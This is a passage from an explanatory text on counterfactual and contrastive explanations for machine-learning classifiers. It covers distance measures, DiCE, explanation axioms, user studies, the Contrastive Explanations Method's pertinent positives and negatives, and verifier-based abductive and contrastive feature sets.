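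The distance must also combine numeric and categorical features. *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations via Denial Constraints* (2026) describes the common practice of measuring the two separately and adding them, sometimes with weights. Gower's distance, a well-known version, is an average over all features. A numeric feature contributes its change divided by its range in the data, and a category contributes 0 if it is unchanged and 1 if it is different. A new job type therefore counts as much as going from the lowest income in the data to the highest, and going from a school diploma to a bachelor's degree counts as much as going from a diploma to a doctorate. A search with this distance tends to avoid changing categories, even when they are easy to change in real life.

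*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) distinguishes between which pixels of an image change and how much they change. Straight-line distance combines the two, so changing 100 pixels by 0.5 each gives the same distance, 5, as changing 10,000 pixels by 0.05 each. The first change could point to a specific region of a scan, while the second might be invisible. Summed distance, which adds up the sizes of the individual pixel changes, is 50 for the first and 500 for the second. The paper reports its results under both distances and two others designed to compare images more as people see them.

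Other measures include Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for correlations between features. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, finds that the choice of measure significantly affects the results.

### Ties and diverse sets

Several changes can be equally small. If size is the number of features changed, changing income alone ties with changing savings alone. Summed distance would also give a tie if both weights were 4, because the applicant could split an increase of 1.25 between income and savings in any way. Straight-line distance gives a single answer when the boundary is flat, but not always when it curves. For example, every point on the edge of a circular region is equally far from the centre.

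Near-ties matter just as much. With the MADs above, the change to savings is only about an eighth larger than the change to income, but a method that returns a single answer would omit it. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving several different counterfactuals, and suggest using the local minima reached from different starting points. Of the 29 early methods that Verma and colleagues tabulated in 2020, only eight could return more than one counterfactual for an input.

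The best-known of these is DiCE, which *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (2019) introduced and which *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026) still uses as a standard for comparison. It searches for a whole set of counterfactuals together, by minimising

sum of (loss + λ₁ × distance from x) − λ₂ × det(K)

The loss penalises a counterfactual when its prediction falls short of the foil, and the distance is scaled by the median absolute deviation (MAD). K is a matrix with a row and a column for each counterfactual. Each entry is 1 ÷ (1 + the distance between the row's counterfactual and the column's). The determinant, det(K), is zero if two counterfactuals are identical and approaches 1 as the counterfactuals move apart.

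For two counterfactuals, the determinant is 1 minus the square of their shared entry. If DiCE proposed savings of 2.25 and savings of 2.30 to our applicant, the distance between them would be 0.05, the entry 0.95 and the determinant 0.09. For savings of 2.25 and an income of 2.67, the summed distance is 2.92, the entry is 0.26 and the determinant is 0.93. This pair is more diverse, but the income option is further from the applicant than either savings option. Whoever sets λ₁ and λ₂ decides how much closeness to give up for diversity.

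### Nine axioms and five kinds of answer

Whatever distance they use, these methods all assume that a nearer counterfactual is a better explanation. Amgoud and Cooper examine what such explanations can promise. They define an explanation as a set of feature values and list nine properties, or axioms, that a method might satisfy:

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Success | Every prediction gets at least one explanation |
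| Non-triviality | No explanation is empty |
| Equivalence | Inputs with the same class get the same explanations |
| Feasibility | The explanation cites only values that the input has |
| Coreness | It cites only values that every input in the class has |
| Sceptical validity | Replacing exactly the cited values, with any others, alters the class |
| Novelty | It cites only values that the input does not have |
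| Strong validity | Every input with the cited values has a different class |
| Weak validity | Putting the cited values into this input alters its class |

No method can satisfy all of these properties. Amgoud and Cooper identify seven incompatible combinations, one of which is success, novelty and strong validity. For example, suppose a lamp is on when exactly one of two switches is up. Both are down, and we ask why the lamp is off. The new value "the first switch is up" does not guarantee light, because it leaves the second switch unspecified, and that might be up too. The same is true of the second switch, and with both up the lamp is still off. So no set of new values guarantees a different outcome. Weak validity is easier to satisfy, because it lets us raise one switch and leave the other down.

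They then show that the axioms pick out five types of explanation. Their example is a program that chooses an outing with a friend. It chooses the beach in hot weather. It chooses the mountain if the weather is mild and the friend likes climbing, or if it is freezing and the friend likes skiing. Otherwise it chooses the cinema.

| Type | Defining axioms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Global necessary reason | Coreness, non-triviality | If it is not hot, the choice is never the beach |
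| Local necessary reason | Feasibility, sceptical validity | For a climber in mild weather, any other temperature rules out the mountain |
| Global sufficient reason | Strong validity | Mild weather always rules out the beach |
| Local sceptical sufficient reason | Novelty, strong validity | If the climber had liked reading instead, the mountain would be ruled out in any weather |
| Local credulous sufficient reason | Novelty, weak validity | For a reader in freezing weather, liking skiing would change the cinema to the mountain |

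The last example depends on the weather, since a skier on a mild day also goes to the cinema. Amgoud and Cooper prove that every method that looks for the nearest counterfactual, including DiCE and the method of Wachter and colleagues, gives explanations of this credulous type. "Savings of 2.3" is also credulous, because it would not be enough for someone with a lower income. If the lowest possible income were −2, savings would have to be above 4.5 to guarantee the result for everyone. That explanation would tell the applicant more about the model, but it requires a change almost three times as large as the smallest one.

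A further theorem shows that every method satisfying success, novelty and weak validity amounts to ranking the possible changes and returning the top ones. Any ranking is allowed if it places changes that work above those that do not. Distance is one way to rank them. The axioms therefore give no reason to prefer one distance to another, or to use distance at all.

Amgoud and Cooper conclude that necessary reasons suit people better where they exist, because one short statement covers many possible changes. They base this on psychological findings that people like concise explanations, and did not test it on users. Necessary reasons are rare when features are numbers. Having savings of exactly 1 is not a necessary reason for the applicant's refusal, because savings of 0.9 would also have led to refusal. If we group savings into "up to 2.25" and "above 2.25", being in the lower group is a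 necessary reason for someone with an income of 1, which is close to the ordinary answer that the applicant's savings were too low.

### Whether smaller changes make better explanations

Some form of minimality is clearly useful. If the lender also recorded applicants' shoe sizes and gave them no weight, "savings of 2.3 and larger shoes" would be valid but misleading. A smallest change would never include the shoes, because they would add distance without adding points. We can also exclude them without a distance, by requiring that returning any listed feature to its original value would undo the result. Both "savings of 2.3" and "an income of 2.7" meet this requirement, in any units. We need a distance only to choose between them or to say how much of an increase is enough.

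Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, tested whether people rate smaller changes more highly. They showed each of 167 people some of 85 counterfactuals about edible mushrooms, obesity and heart disease, and asked whether each was understandable, plausible, sufficiently detailed and so on. Across all 85, the combined rating had almost no correlation (below 0.1) with either the number of changed features or the total size of the change. The only measure that correlated significantly with the rating (0.31) was based on whether the altered input was closer to real examples of its new class than to those of other classes.

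Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms but fuller explanations for obesity, and found no pattern for heart disease. These preferences would run the other way if the scores were not reversed before analysis, since 1 meant "definitely yes" on the questionnaire and 4 meant "definitely no". The overall correlation is weak either way, but it may understate the effect of size, because all the counterfactuals came from one method that already aimed for small changes, and 25 to 30 counterfactuals per subject were enough to reliably detect only strong relationships.

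People may also judge the size of a change differently from the formula. Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, asked people to choose between two ways of getting a loan. In a pilot, people chose the option that was nearer by a standard summed distance about 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing. In a larger study, the researchers first estimated how hard each person found it to change each feature, and weighted the changes accordingly. People then chose the option nearer by this weighted distance over the one nearer by the standard distance 80 per cent of the time.

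*Towards Realistic Models of Change*, a 2026 thesis, reports that standard distances are still the usual choice and argues for considering the user's perspective as well. For our applicant, weighting each change by how hard they find it could easily switch the advice from raising savings to raising income. If they find savings twice as hard to increase as income, the change of 1.25 in savings counts as 2.5, and the smallest change is to raise income by 1.67.

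## What must be present and what must be absent

A counterfactual explanation can add something to an input, remove something or do both, and the searches described so far treat these changes alike. Doctors distinguish between them. A patient with a cough, a cold and a fever could have flu or pneumonia, and a doctor would diagnose flu partly because the patient has no chills or sputum (phlegm). The cough, cold and fever are pertinent positives, whose presence supports the diagnosis, and the chills and sputum are pertinent negatives, whose absence supports it.

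*Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) applied both terms to neural networks. A pertinent positive is a minimal part of the input that is enough by itself for the network to give the same class. A pertinent negative is a minimal addition that would change the class, so it must be absent for the prediction to hold. A pertinent negative is therefore a counterfactual explanation that only adds to the input. A pertinent positive does not answer a why-not question by itself, because it shows how much of the input we could delete without changing the output.

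The medical analogy is inexact. A doctor who knows that a patient has a cough, a cold and a fever, but has not yet asked about chills, cannot make the diagnosis. To test those three symptoms on a network, we would set every other feature to zero, which represents a patient who has no chills rather than one who has not been asked. A pertinent positive therefore depends on the absence of features that it does not list.

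The terms are also easy to reverse. *Contrastive Explanation Method*, a guide page from the Alan Turing Institute, describes pertinent negatives as features whose removal would change the prediction, such as late payments on a refused loan application. It calls extra income a pertinent positive. Under the 2018 definition, the late payments could only be a pertinent positive for the refusal, and the extra income would be a pertinent negative.

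### The Contrastive Explanations Method

Dhurandhar and colleagues' Contrastive Explanations Method (CEM) finds a pertinent negative by minimising

c × loss + β × (sum of |δ|) + (sum of δ²) + γ × (reconstruction error)

over perturbations δ that only add to the input. The loss is

max(score of the fact − highest score of any other class, −κ)

The first part of the loss is a hinge loss on the margin after the change, which is the fact's logit minus the highest logit among the other classes. This loss falls as the margin decreases, then stays flat once the margin reaches −κ. The number κ (kappa) sets how far ahead the new class must be. If κ is zero, another class only has to tie with the fact.

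The next two terms, the summed distance and the square of the straight-line distance, form a penalty called the elastic net, which favours changes that are few and moderate. The last term uses an autoencoder, a second network that learns to compress and reconstruct typical images. It reconstructs unusual images badly, so a large error suggests that the altered image is implausible. The researchers leave this term out when they have no good autoencoder for the data.

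For a pertinent positive, δ is what remains of the input after deletion, so each pixel must lie between zero and its original brightness. The penalties now keep this remaining part small. The loss is the highest score of any other class minus the score of the fact, again with a floor of −κ. It is lowest when the network still assigns the remaining part to the original class.

Each iteration of the search takes a step that reduces the smooth terms, then shrinks every entry of δ towards zero by β, then resets any entry outside the permitted range. This reset, called projection, separates additions from deletions. With β at 0.1, entries of 0.25, 0.06 and −0.30 would shrink to 0.15, 0 and −0.20. A pertinent negative can only add, so projection would then change the −0.20 to 0.

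After each 1,000-step search, the program changes c and searches again, trying nine values in all. If no perturbation has changed the class, it multiplies c by ten. Otherwise, it lowers c to look for a smaller change. Of the perturbations that reach a loss of zero, it returns the one with the smallest elastic-net penalty. Artelt and Hammer (2020), in *Efficient computation of contrastive explanations*, object that nothing guarantees the quality of the result, which can depend heavily on the penalty weights.

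The four-pixel classifier shows how a pertinent positive can differ from an attribution, since part of an input can be sufficient for a prediction while contributing little to its margin. Suppose a black pixel counts as absent. If we keep only pixel 4, the logits are −0.5 for cat, −0.1 for chicken and −0.2 for dog, so the prediction is still "chicken". No other pixel is sufficient on its own. Yet pixel 4 lowered the chicken logit, and in the full image it contributed only a third of the margin over cat and almost none of the margin over dog. If we require a margin of 1 over both rivals, the smallest sufficient set is pixels 1 and 2.

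This image has no pertinent negative. Pixel 3 is the only one that raises the score of cat or dog relative to chicken, and even at full brightness it leaves chicken ahead of cat by 0.9 and dog by 1.0. Blacking out pixel 1 would change the prediction to "dog", but that is a deletion. Dhurandhar and colleagues write that one can "almost always" find both kinds of explanation, but that must depend on how much can be added to the input.

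### Digits, invoices and brain scans

Dhurandhar and colleagues first tried CEM on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with a network that was 99.4 per cent accurate. For one image of a 3, the pertinent negative was a short horizontal line at the top that would have turned it into a 5. Another line turned a 4 into a 9. Anyone can recognise these changes, but LIME and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the two methods compared with CEM, could not produce them. LRP is an attribution method that passes the output score back through the layers to the pixels.

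The autoencoder made the results look better. A small part of the tail was enough to keep one image classified as a 2 without the autoencoder, while the pertinent positive found with it had a thicker tail and more of the curve. But if the network needs only that small part, the smaller result is more informative, and the fuller one makes the network's criteria look closer to ours than they are.

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, found that the few pixels that are enough for a network to classify an image can be meaningless to people. They kept only the 5 per cent of pixels that best preserved the network's confidence in each image from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. One network classified these reduced images with 92.5 per cent accuracy, the same as for full images. Four people averaged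 19.2 per cent on a sample of them. Carter and colleagues conclude that a faithful method should sometimes return pixels that make no sense to people, and that methods which favour human-looking answers may mislead users.

The second test concerned invoices that a large company's approval team had labelled as low, medium or high risk. The network was 91.6 per cent accurate. Experts reviewed explanations for 15 invoices from each class, of which the paper prints three:

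| Predicted risk | Features present | Pertinent positives | Pertinent negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Unusually high spending, registered vendor, business ID number | Registered vendor, business ID number | Vendor in a high-risk country |
| Medium | Registered vendor, risky commodity, high-risk country | Registered vendor, risky commodity | Vendor on a list of forbidden parties |
| High | Unusually high spending, risky commodity, low financial maturity, PO box only | Unusually high spending, risky commodity, PO box only | Registered vendor, business ID number |

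The experts accepted 90.3 per cent of CEM's pertinent positives and 94.7 per cent of its pertinent negatives. For LIME and LRP, the researchers used the features with positive relevance in place of pertinent positives, and the experts accepted 86.6 per cent of LIME's and 88.2 per cent of LRP's. Each of the 45 invoices accounts for 2.2 percentage points, so CEM's lead amounts to one or two invoices. The researchers had no rival method to compare with CEM on pertinent negatives, which are the new part of the method.

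Expert approval also does not show that an explanation is faithful to the network. The experts judged whether the cited features were suitable grounds for the classification, so they could approve an explanation whose features had little influence on the network. They might also reject an explanation that correctly showed the network relying on a quirk of the data.

In the third test, a single-layer network classified people as autistic or not from brain scans, using the strength of the connections between 200 brain regions. The researchers examined ten people, five from each predicted class. For four of the five whom the network classified as autistic, the pertinent positives were mostly connections involving the brain's visual network. For all five, the pertinent negatives tended to involve the default mode network, a group of regions that is most active at rest. The pattern was reversed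 for the other five. Dhurandhar and colleagues note that this agrees with earlier research on autism.

I don't think this agreement counts for much. The network was about 61 per cent accurate on a data set of 147 autistic and 146 other people, where always guessing the same class would be right about half the time. An explanation should reflect what the classifier does, including its mistakes, so there is no particular reason to expect it to match the neuroscience.

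Dhurandhar and colleagues also fed the explanations back into the three networks. Every pertinent positive kept the class and every pertinent negative changed it, which they present as evidence that the method can be trusted. But the program only returns perturbations that have already passed this test. The 100 per cent figure is useful confirmation that the explanations are valid, but pixel 4 in our example would also score 100 per cent.

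*Model Agnostic Contrastive Explanations for Structured Data* (Dhurandhar, Pedapati and colleagues, 2019), a later paper from the same group, came closer to testing faithfulness. It adapted CEM to tabular data and to models that users can only query. Some of the models were decision trees, which reach a class through a series of questions about features, so we can see which features a prediction used. In two data sets, for over 80 per cent of inputs, the pertinent positives tended to match questions near the top of the tree and the pertinent negatives those near the bottom. This is better evidence than approval by experts, although the trees had at most five levels and deep networks have no such questions to compare explanations with.

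The paper also scored the method against "ideal" explanations, but this comparison is partly circular because the method's own answer sometimes served as the ideal. The paper used a training example that met the definition unless the method's answer was closer to the baseline.

### What counts as absent

CEM needs a baseline, a value for each feature that means the feature is absent. Black works for white digits on a black background, but most data have no obvious equivalent. According to the 2019 paper, zero "can be unrealistic" as a baseline, and a model may classify even a blank image with high confidence.

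The choice of baseline matters in the loan model. Suppose the baseline is the average applicant, at (0, 0). The lender would refuse that applicant too, so nothing has to be present for a refusal, and the pertinent positive for our applicant at (1, 1) is empty. Artelt and Hammer note this problem and suggest giving only the pertinent negative in such cases. Here, that could be the increase in savings to just over 2.25.

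If the baseline is instead the successful applicant at (3, 2), a feature is "present" to the extent that it differs from that applicant's. An income of 1 with savings of 2 scores −1, so the low income is enough for a refusal and is a pertinent positive. The low savings are not, because savings of 1 with an income of 3 score 1. Adding to what is present would mean reducing income or savings further, which cannot lead to an approval, so there is no pertinent negative. Changing the baseline therefore changes the explanation from missing savings alone to low income alone.

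Dhurandhar and colleagues' 2019 paper recommends that users supply the baseline. If they don't, it uses the median for numbers and the most common value for categories, on the grounds that rare values are more interesting. For categories, the distance from the baseline depends on how rare a value is. If 11 people in the data have value A, 6 have B and 1 has C, the distances are 0, 0.5 and 1. A pertinent negative can never move a feature closer to the baseline, so an applicant with the rarest type of job could not learn from one that a more common job would have got them the loan.

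The difficulty persists in software. One version of the method lets users set a "no information" value for each feature. Its documentation, Seldon's *CEM*, describes the median or mean as a naive default and stresses that choosing the value usually requires knowledge of the subject.

### Adding features to colour images

The baseline problem is worse in colour photographs. If a dark object stands in front of a bright wall, brightening its pixels would make it fade into the wall, but CEM's rule would count the change as an addition. *Leveraging Latent Features for Local Explanations* (Luss, Chen and colleagues, 2019), by much of the original CEM team, avoids this by adding recognisable attributes, such as make-up, instead of brightness.

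Each attribute has a function whose value is higher when more of the attribute is present. To find a pertinent negative, the search looks for an image that gets a different class, penalises any fall in these values and favours as few increases as possible. It alters the image through a generative model, a network that produces realistic images from a short list of numbers called latent features. Further penalties keep the new image and its latent features close to the originals.

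Luss and colleagues tested this on celebrity faces that a network had classified by age, sex and whether the person was smiling. They trained a separate network to detect each of 11 attributes, including lipstick, black hair and high cheekbones. They had no labelled attributes for photographs of skin lesions, so they used a generative model to find latent features and picked ten that seemed to correspond to size, roundness, darkness and border clarity. One lesion was classified as a melanoma rather than an ordinary mole because it was not rounder, which fits medical knowledge that melanomas tend to be asymmetrical.

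These explanations are much easier to read than scattered pixels, but they can only use attributes on the list. For a young man who was not smiling, the pertinent negative was "high cheekbones". In the altered picture, his mouth was also wider and had a closed-mouth smile, but no attribute described the mouth. The cheekbone detector probably responded to the way a smile lifts the cheeks. Luss and colleagues leave the effect of errors in the attribute functions to future work.

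The rule against deletions is also only a penalty here, so the search sometimes breaks it. For example, the network reclassified one woman's picture as a man's after the search added a single hair colour and removed her fringe.

To find pertinent positives, the method keeps whole patches of the image. On the faces, it kept about 11 of 200 patches on average. These patches always preserved the class, which Luss and colleagues acknowledge is true "by definition". LIME's selections averaged 66 patches and preserved the class 57 per cent of the time.

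The paper also ran the original CEM on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes. CEM could not find a pertinent negative for one pair of trousers, and in other cases it changed a few pixels in ways that had no visible meaning. The new method turned the trousers into a coat by adding sleeves and fabric. CEM had evidently worked unusually well on handwritten digits because their strokes are simple.

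Across two surveys, 200 participants rated the new explanations of faces as slightly more useful than those from LIME and Grad-CAM, a heat-map method. This lead came from the pertinent negatives, while the pertinent positives did about as well as Grad-CAM. However, the pertinent negatives came with a description in words and the other explanations only highlighted parts of the picture, so the description may explain their higher ratings.

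### Letting the user choose the foil

CEM's loss compares the fact with whichever other class scores highest, so the foil is the class that is easiest to reach by adding features. The medium-risk invoice could have moved towards low or high risk, and the foil was high risk because that change was smaller. But the vendor would probably want to know why the invoice was not low risk, and being absent from a list of forbidden parties does not explain that. The risky commodity might, but a pertinent negative cannot include it because pertinent negatives only add features.

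The first half of this problem is easy to solve by replacing the highest rival score in the loss with the score of the foil the user has in mind. Artelt and Hammer define pertinent negatives this way, as the smallest summed change that gives a named class. But they also allow deletions, so their pertinent negative is an ordinary counterfactual explanation and no longer identifies what is missing.

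*CX-ToM* (Akula, Wang and colleagues, 2021) allows both kinds of change but lists them separately. In its example, the answer to "why goat rather than sheep?" is that the animal has a beard and horns and lacks wool. The program finds such concepts by grouping image patches that the network represents similarly, then searches for the fewest to add or remove. It makes these changes to the network's internal values instead of producing a new picture. Users can choose the foil, or the program can choose one based on an estimate of what they already understand.

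Akula and colleagues tested whether people could predict a network's output on new photographs after studying explanations for 25 others. People with no background in the field scored 21.4 per cent without explanations, 51.0 per cent with CEM and 69.1 per cent with the new explanations, before any tailoring to the user. These results suggest that concepts and a relevant foil help, but each group had only 12 people, and the researchers had removed noisy concepts and explanations by hand. The comparison also put CEM at a disadvantage, because the network classified colour photographs, which Luss and colleagues had said CEM could not handle.

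### Whether networks respond to absences

*What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) shows that networks respond to the absence of concepts as well as their presence, which makes pertinent negatives more interesting. A neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an image lowers the neuron's activation (its output value). This requires only a negative weight from an earlier neuron that detects the concept, and some other input that keeps the activation up when the concept is missing.

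They looked for this effect in networks trained on ImageNet. For each neuron in a late layer, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a small patch into a corner of each. In one network, the average activation was 2.98 without a patch, 2.68 with a random patch, and 0.94 with a patch chosen because it activated the neuron least. The suppressing patches often came from similar classes. For example, features of Leonbergers, a breed of dog, suppressed one neuron that responded to border collies.

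Hesse and colleagues criticise CEM for treating black pixels as absence, since black can be a meaningful part of a photograph. They also object to counterfactual methods that swap part of one image for part of another. If we replace a collie's snout with a Leonberger's and the predicted class changes, we can't tell whether the original prediction depended on the collie's snout being present or the Leonberger's being absent. CEM's restriction to additions would separate these possibilities if we could add a snout without covering anything else that matters.

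The distinction matters when correcting a faulty network. Hesse and colleagues trained a network on skin photographs in which every benign lesion had a colourful patch next to it and no malignant lesion did. A standard correction discourages the network from using the patch as evidence for "benign". When the researchers put patches next to malignant lesions instead, the corrected network recognised only 17 per cent of those lesions, because it still treated the absence of a patch as evidence for "malignant".

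Discouraging that as well raised the figure to 43 per cent. On images without patches, overall accuracy rose from 77 to 81 per cent, matching a network trained without the bias. The network probably kept some of the bias, since it still missed more than half of the malignant lesions with patches, although Hesse and colleagues conclude that they had removed it. A heat map of a malignant lesion could not have revealed the problem, because the patch that mattered was not in the image.

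## Feature sets proved to be minimal

The Contrastive Explanations Method tests a pertinent positive with every other feature at its baseline, so the same features might not be enough to produce the prediction when the others take different values. Formal explanation methods meet a stricter standard by proving that a set of features is enough whatever values the others take, whereas searches for nearby inputs try only some of the possibilities.

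### Sets that guarantee an output and sets that can change it

An abductive set is a minimal set of features that guarantees the output. While those features keep their actual values, no change to the others can alter the prediction. A contrastive set is a minimal set of features that can alter the output if we let them change and hold everything else fixed. The definitions in Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, amount to the following conditions on a set S, where v is the actual input, M is the model and k is its prediction:

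- **Abductive:** for every input x that matches v on all features in S, M(x) = k.
- **Contrastive:** for some input x that matches v on all features outside S, M(x) ≠ k.

Suppose a lender approves anyone who has a job (A) and either savings (B) or a guarantor (C). An applicant with all three gets the loan. The job and the savings are enough for approval, and so are the job and the guarantor, so the abductive sets are {A, B} and {A, C}. Losing the job would lead to a refusal, and so would losing both the savings and the guarantor, but losing only one of those two would not. The contrastive sets are therefore {A} and {B, C}.

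Both {A} and {B, C} are subset-minimal, which means that neither would still be contrastive if we removed a feature. Only {A} is also smallest in number, because no contrastive set has fewer features.

Every abductive set shares at least one feature with every contrastive set, both in this example and in general. If we fixed a set of features that included neither B nor C, the savings and the guarantor could both disappear and the lender would refuse. A set that guarantees approval must therefore contain at least one feature from each contrastive set. Any set that does so guarantees approval, because the features left free cannot include a whole contrastive set. So the abductive sets are the minimal sets that "hit", or share a feature with, every contrastive set. Likewise, the contrastive sets are the minimal sets that hit every abductive set. In this example, the minimal sets that hit both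 {A, B} and {A, C} are the contrastive sets {A} and {B, C}.

Alexey Ignatiev and colleagues used this hitting-set duality in 2020 to find both kinds of set together, with an algorithm that Canizales and colleagues adapt. It proposes a minimal set that hits every contrastive set found so far, and tests whether fixing it guarantees the output. For the rule above, it could run like this:

1. It has no contrastive sets yet, so it fixes nothing. The output can change, and the program shrinks the free features {A, B, C} to the contrastive set {B, C}.
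2. It fixes B, which hits {B, C}. The output can still change, and the free features {A, C} shrink to {A}.
3. It fixes {A, B}, which hits both sets and guarantees approval. This is an abductive set.
4. It fixes {A, C}, which also works. No other candidates remain, so the list is complete.

If each pixel can take any brightness from 0 to 1, the four-pixel image that the small classifier labelled "chicken" has three contrastive sets, {1}, {2, 3} and {2, 4}, and two abductive sets, {1, 2} and {1, 3, 4}. Pixel 4 alone was a pertinent positive because it kept the class when the other pixels were black. It is not an abductive set, because making pixel 3 white as well would change the prediction to "dog".

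The condition M(x) ≠ k accepts any class other than k as the foil. Changing pixel 1 alone can produce "dog" but not "cat", while the other two contrastive sets, {2, 3} and {2, 4}, can produce "cat" but not "dog". To answer "why not cat?", we would therefore require M(x) = cat instead, which gives only those two sets.

A contrastive set lists features but not the values they should take, so the refused loan applicant would not learn from {savings} how much to save. A program may find an altered input while establishing the set, but that input can differ from the original by much more than is needed to change the prediction.

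### What a verifier proves

Nobody can try every input, so these methods use a neural network verifier, a program that proves statements about all the inputs in a region. To check a candidate set, the verifier fixes the features in the set at their actual values and lets the others vary within stated limits. It tries to prove that the predicted class's margin over every other class stays above zero. If it finds an exception, the candidate fails, and the free features contain a contrastive set.

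For a single-layer network, the check takes a few lines of arithmetic. With pixels 1 and 2 fixed, the margin of "chicken" over "cat" is lowest, at 0.5, when pixel 3 is white and pixel 4 is black. The lowest margin over "dog" is 0.9. Both margins are positive, so fixing the two pixels guarantees the prediction "chicken".

The usual way to find an abductive set starts with every feature fixed. It then frees the features one at a time, and fixes a feature again if the guarantee fails. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) uses this method as its baseline. The method takes one check per feature, but the result depends on the order. In the order 1, 2, 3, 4, it ends with {1, 3, 4}, because once pixel 2 is free, pixels 3 and 4 must stay fixed. In the order 4, 3, 2, 1, it ends with {1, 2}. Finding the set with the fewest features can take a number of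 checks that grows exponentially with the number of features.

The limits on the free features are part of the explanation. For the refused applicant, whose score was −5, changing them can even swap the two kinds of set:

| Largest change allowed in each feature | Contrastive sets | Abductive sets |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | {income}, {savings} | {income, savings} |
| 1 unit | {income, savings} | {income}, {savings} |
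| 0.5 units | None | The empty set |

With a limit of 1 unit, neither feature can make up the 5 points alone. Both must change to get an approval, so holding either one fixed guarantees a refusal. With a limit of 0.5, no permitted change leads to an approval, so the refusal is guaranteed even with no feature held fixed.

The region also includes inputs that never occur. If a lender records age and years of work experience, the verifier checks cases such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of experience unless a constraint rules them out. A contrastive set may depend entirely on such an impossible applicant, and an abductive set may contain an extra feature only to exclude one. In both cases, the proof is still correct for the region as a whole.

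### A why-not search through linear regions

Hidden layers make each check much harder. Many networks pass their hidden values through the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so each neuron is either on or off. While the pattern of on and off neurons stays the same, the network is a linear function and is as easy to check as the four-pixel classifier. But n neurons have up to 2ⁿ patterns, which is about a million for 20 neurons. Many patterns never occur, but exact verification is still NP-hard, and its running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

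Woods, Ryan and Alexander (2026), in *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks*, use these patterns to answer why-not questions about a named foil. Each pattern corresponds to a region of inputs with flat sides. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Run the input through the network and record which neurons are on.
2. Use linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, to check whether any input in the same region would produce the foil.
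3. If one would, answer with the formula for the margin of the fact over the foil in that region.
4. Otherwise, switch one neuron and check the new region. Try every single switch, then every pair, and so on.
5. Stop at the first region that can produce the foil, and answer with the conditions that separate it from the original region.

The search may have to check all 2ⁿ patterns. Woods and colleagues expect it to finish quickly in practice because a single suitable region is enough, but they report no experiments, network sizes or runtimes.

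This search treats the region with the fewest switched neurons as the nearest, but that region may not contain the nearest input. In the earlier example, the network's score dipped as savings rose from 1, then passed zero at 2, but it also passed zero at −2 as savings fell. If the dip ends because a neuron switches on at 1.5, savings below −2 are in the applicant's own region. The algorithm would stop there without switching any neurons and never reach the approval at 2, which is only one unit away.

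The answers can also be hard to read. Each condition is an inequality that may involve every input feature, which might be manageable for a controller with a few sensors but not for a photograph. Woods and colleagues suggest making the weights sparser, so that each condition involves fewer features. They also point out that some regions lie far outside a system's real operating range, and the why-not search can stop in one.

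### Larger networks and looser bounds

*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) avoids exact verification for most of the work. It computes a linear upper bound on how far any other class could get ahead of the fact, then adds up the most that each free feature could contribute to that lead. If the total is at or below zero for every other class, all the free features can vary together without changing the prediction.

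Adding up the contributions matters because features that are harmless separately may not be harmless together. In the rule with the job, savings and guarantor, we can free either the savings or the guarantor, but not both. FAME frees a batch of features, recalculates tighter limits and looks for more. A set that passes guarantees the output, but because the limits are loose, it may contain unnecessary features.

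Boumazouza and colleagues compared FAME with VERIX+, an earlier method that uses an exact verifier, on images of handwritten digits and traffic signs. The fully connected networks had two hidden layers of ten neurons each. The convolutional networks, which apply small filters across the image, had two convolutional layers and a layer of 20 neurons. The table gives the average number of features in the abductive set and the average time per image.

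| Network | VERIX+ | FAME | FAME followed by VERIX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 in 14 s | 225 in 9 s | 224 in 14 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 in 57 s | 122 in 6 s | 114 in 34 s |
| Signs, fully connected | 313 in 56 s | 333 in 5 s | 333 in 9 s |
| Signs, convolutional | 338 in 185 s | 322 in 7 s | 322 in 138 s |

FAME alone was faster than VERIX+ on all four networks and produced smaller sets on three. This was possible even though VERIX+'s sets are subset-minimal, because a subset-minimal set does not always have the fewest features.

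The guarantees allowed each free feature to change by only 0.05 for digits and 0.01 for signs. For the convolutional digit network, the explanation is therefore that 122 of the 784 pixels must stay the same while the rest change almost imperceptibly. This is useful for checking robustness but does little to explain why the image is a 7 rather than a 1.

On a deeper network with five convolutional layers, which classified small colour photographs, exact methods ran out of time or memory. FAME's first round freed only about 6 of 1,024 pixels. Repeated rounds freed 476 on average, in about 32 minutes per image on a data-centre graphics processor, but more than half the picture still had to stay fixed. Boumazouza and colleagues also report an average of 241 freed pixels for the complete procedure. That procedure adds a step that can only free more pixels, so the two averages presumably cover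 different images.

### Concepts in place of pixels

Canizales and colleagues make the sets readable by building them from concepts such as "wheel" and "forest". They use CLIP, a model that represents images and captions in the same numerical space, to obtain a direction for each of 150 to 300 words. Their program translates a vision network's internal values into that space, erases some concepts, translates the result back and checks the prediction. A set of concepts is abductive if erasing all the others preserves the predicted class, and contrastive if erasing only that set changes it.

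They applied this to CLIP itself and to ResNet18 and VGG19, two standard image networks with roughly 11 million and 140 million weights. The method can handle far larger networks than FAME did because each check runs only the last part of the network, once. The fastest combinations of methods took 5 to 10 minutes for 700 images. A more thorough search averaged about five hours with one way of erasing concepts, and some combinations exceeded a ten-hour limit.

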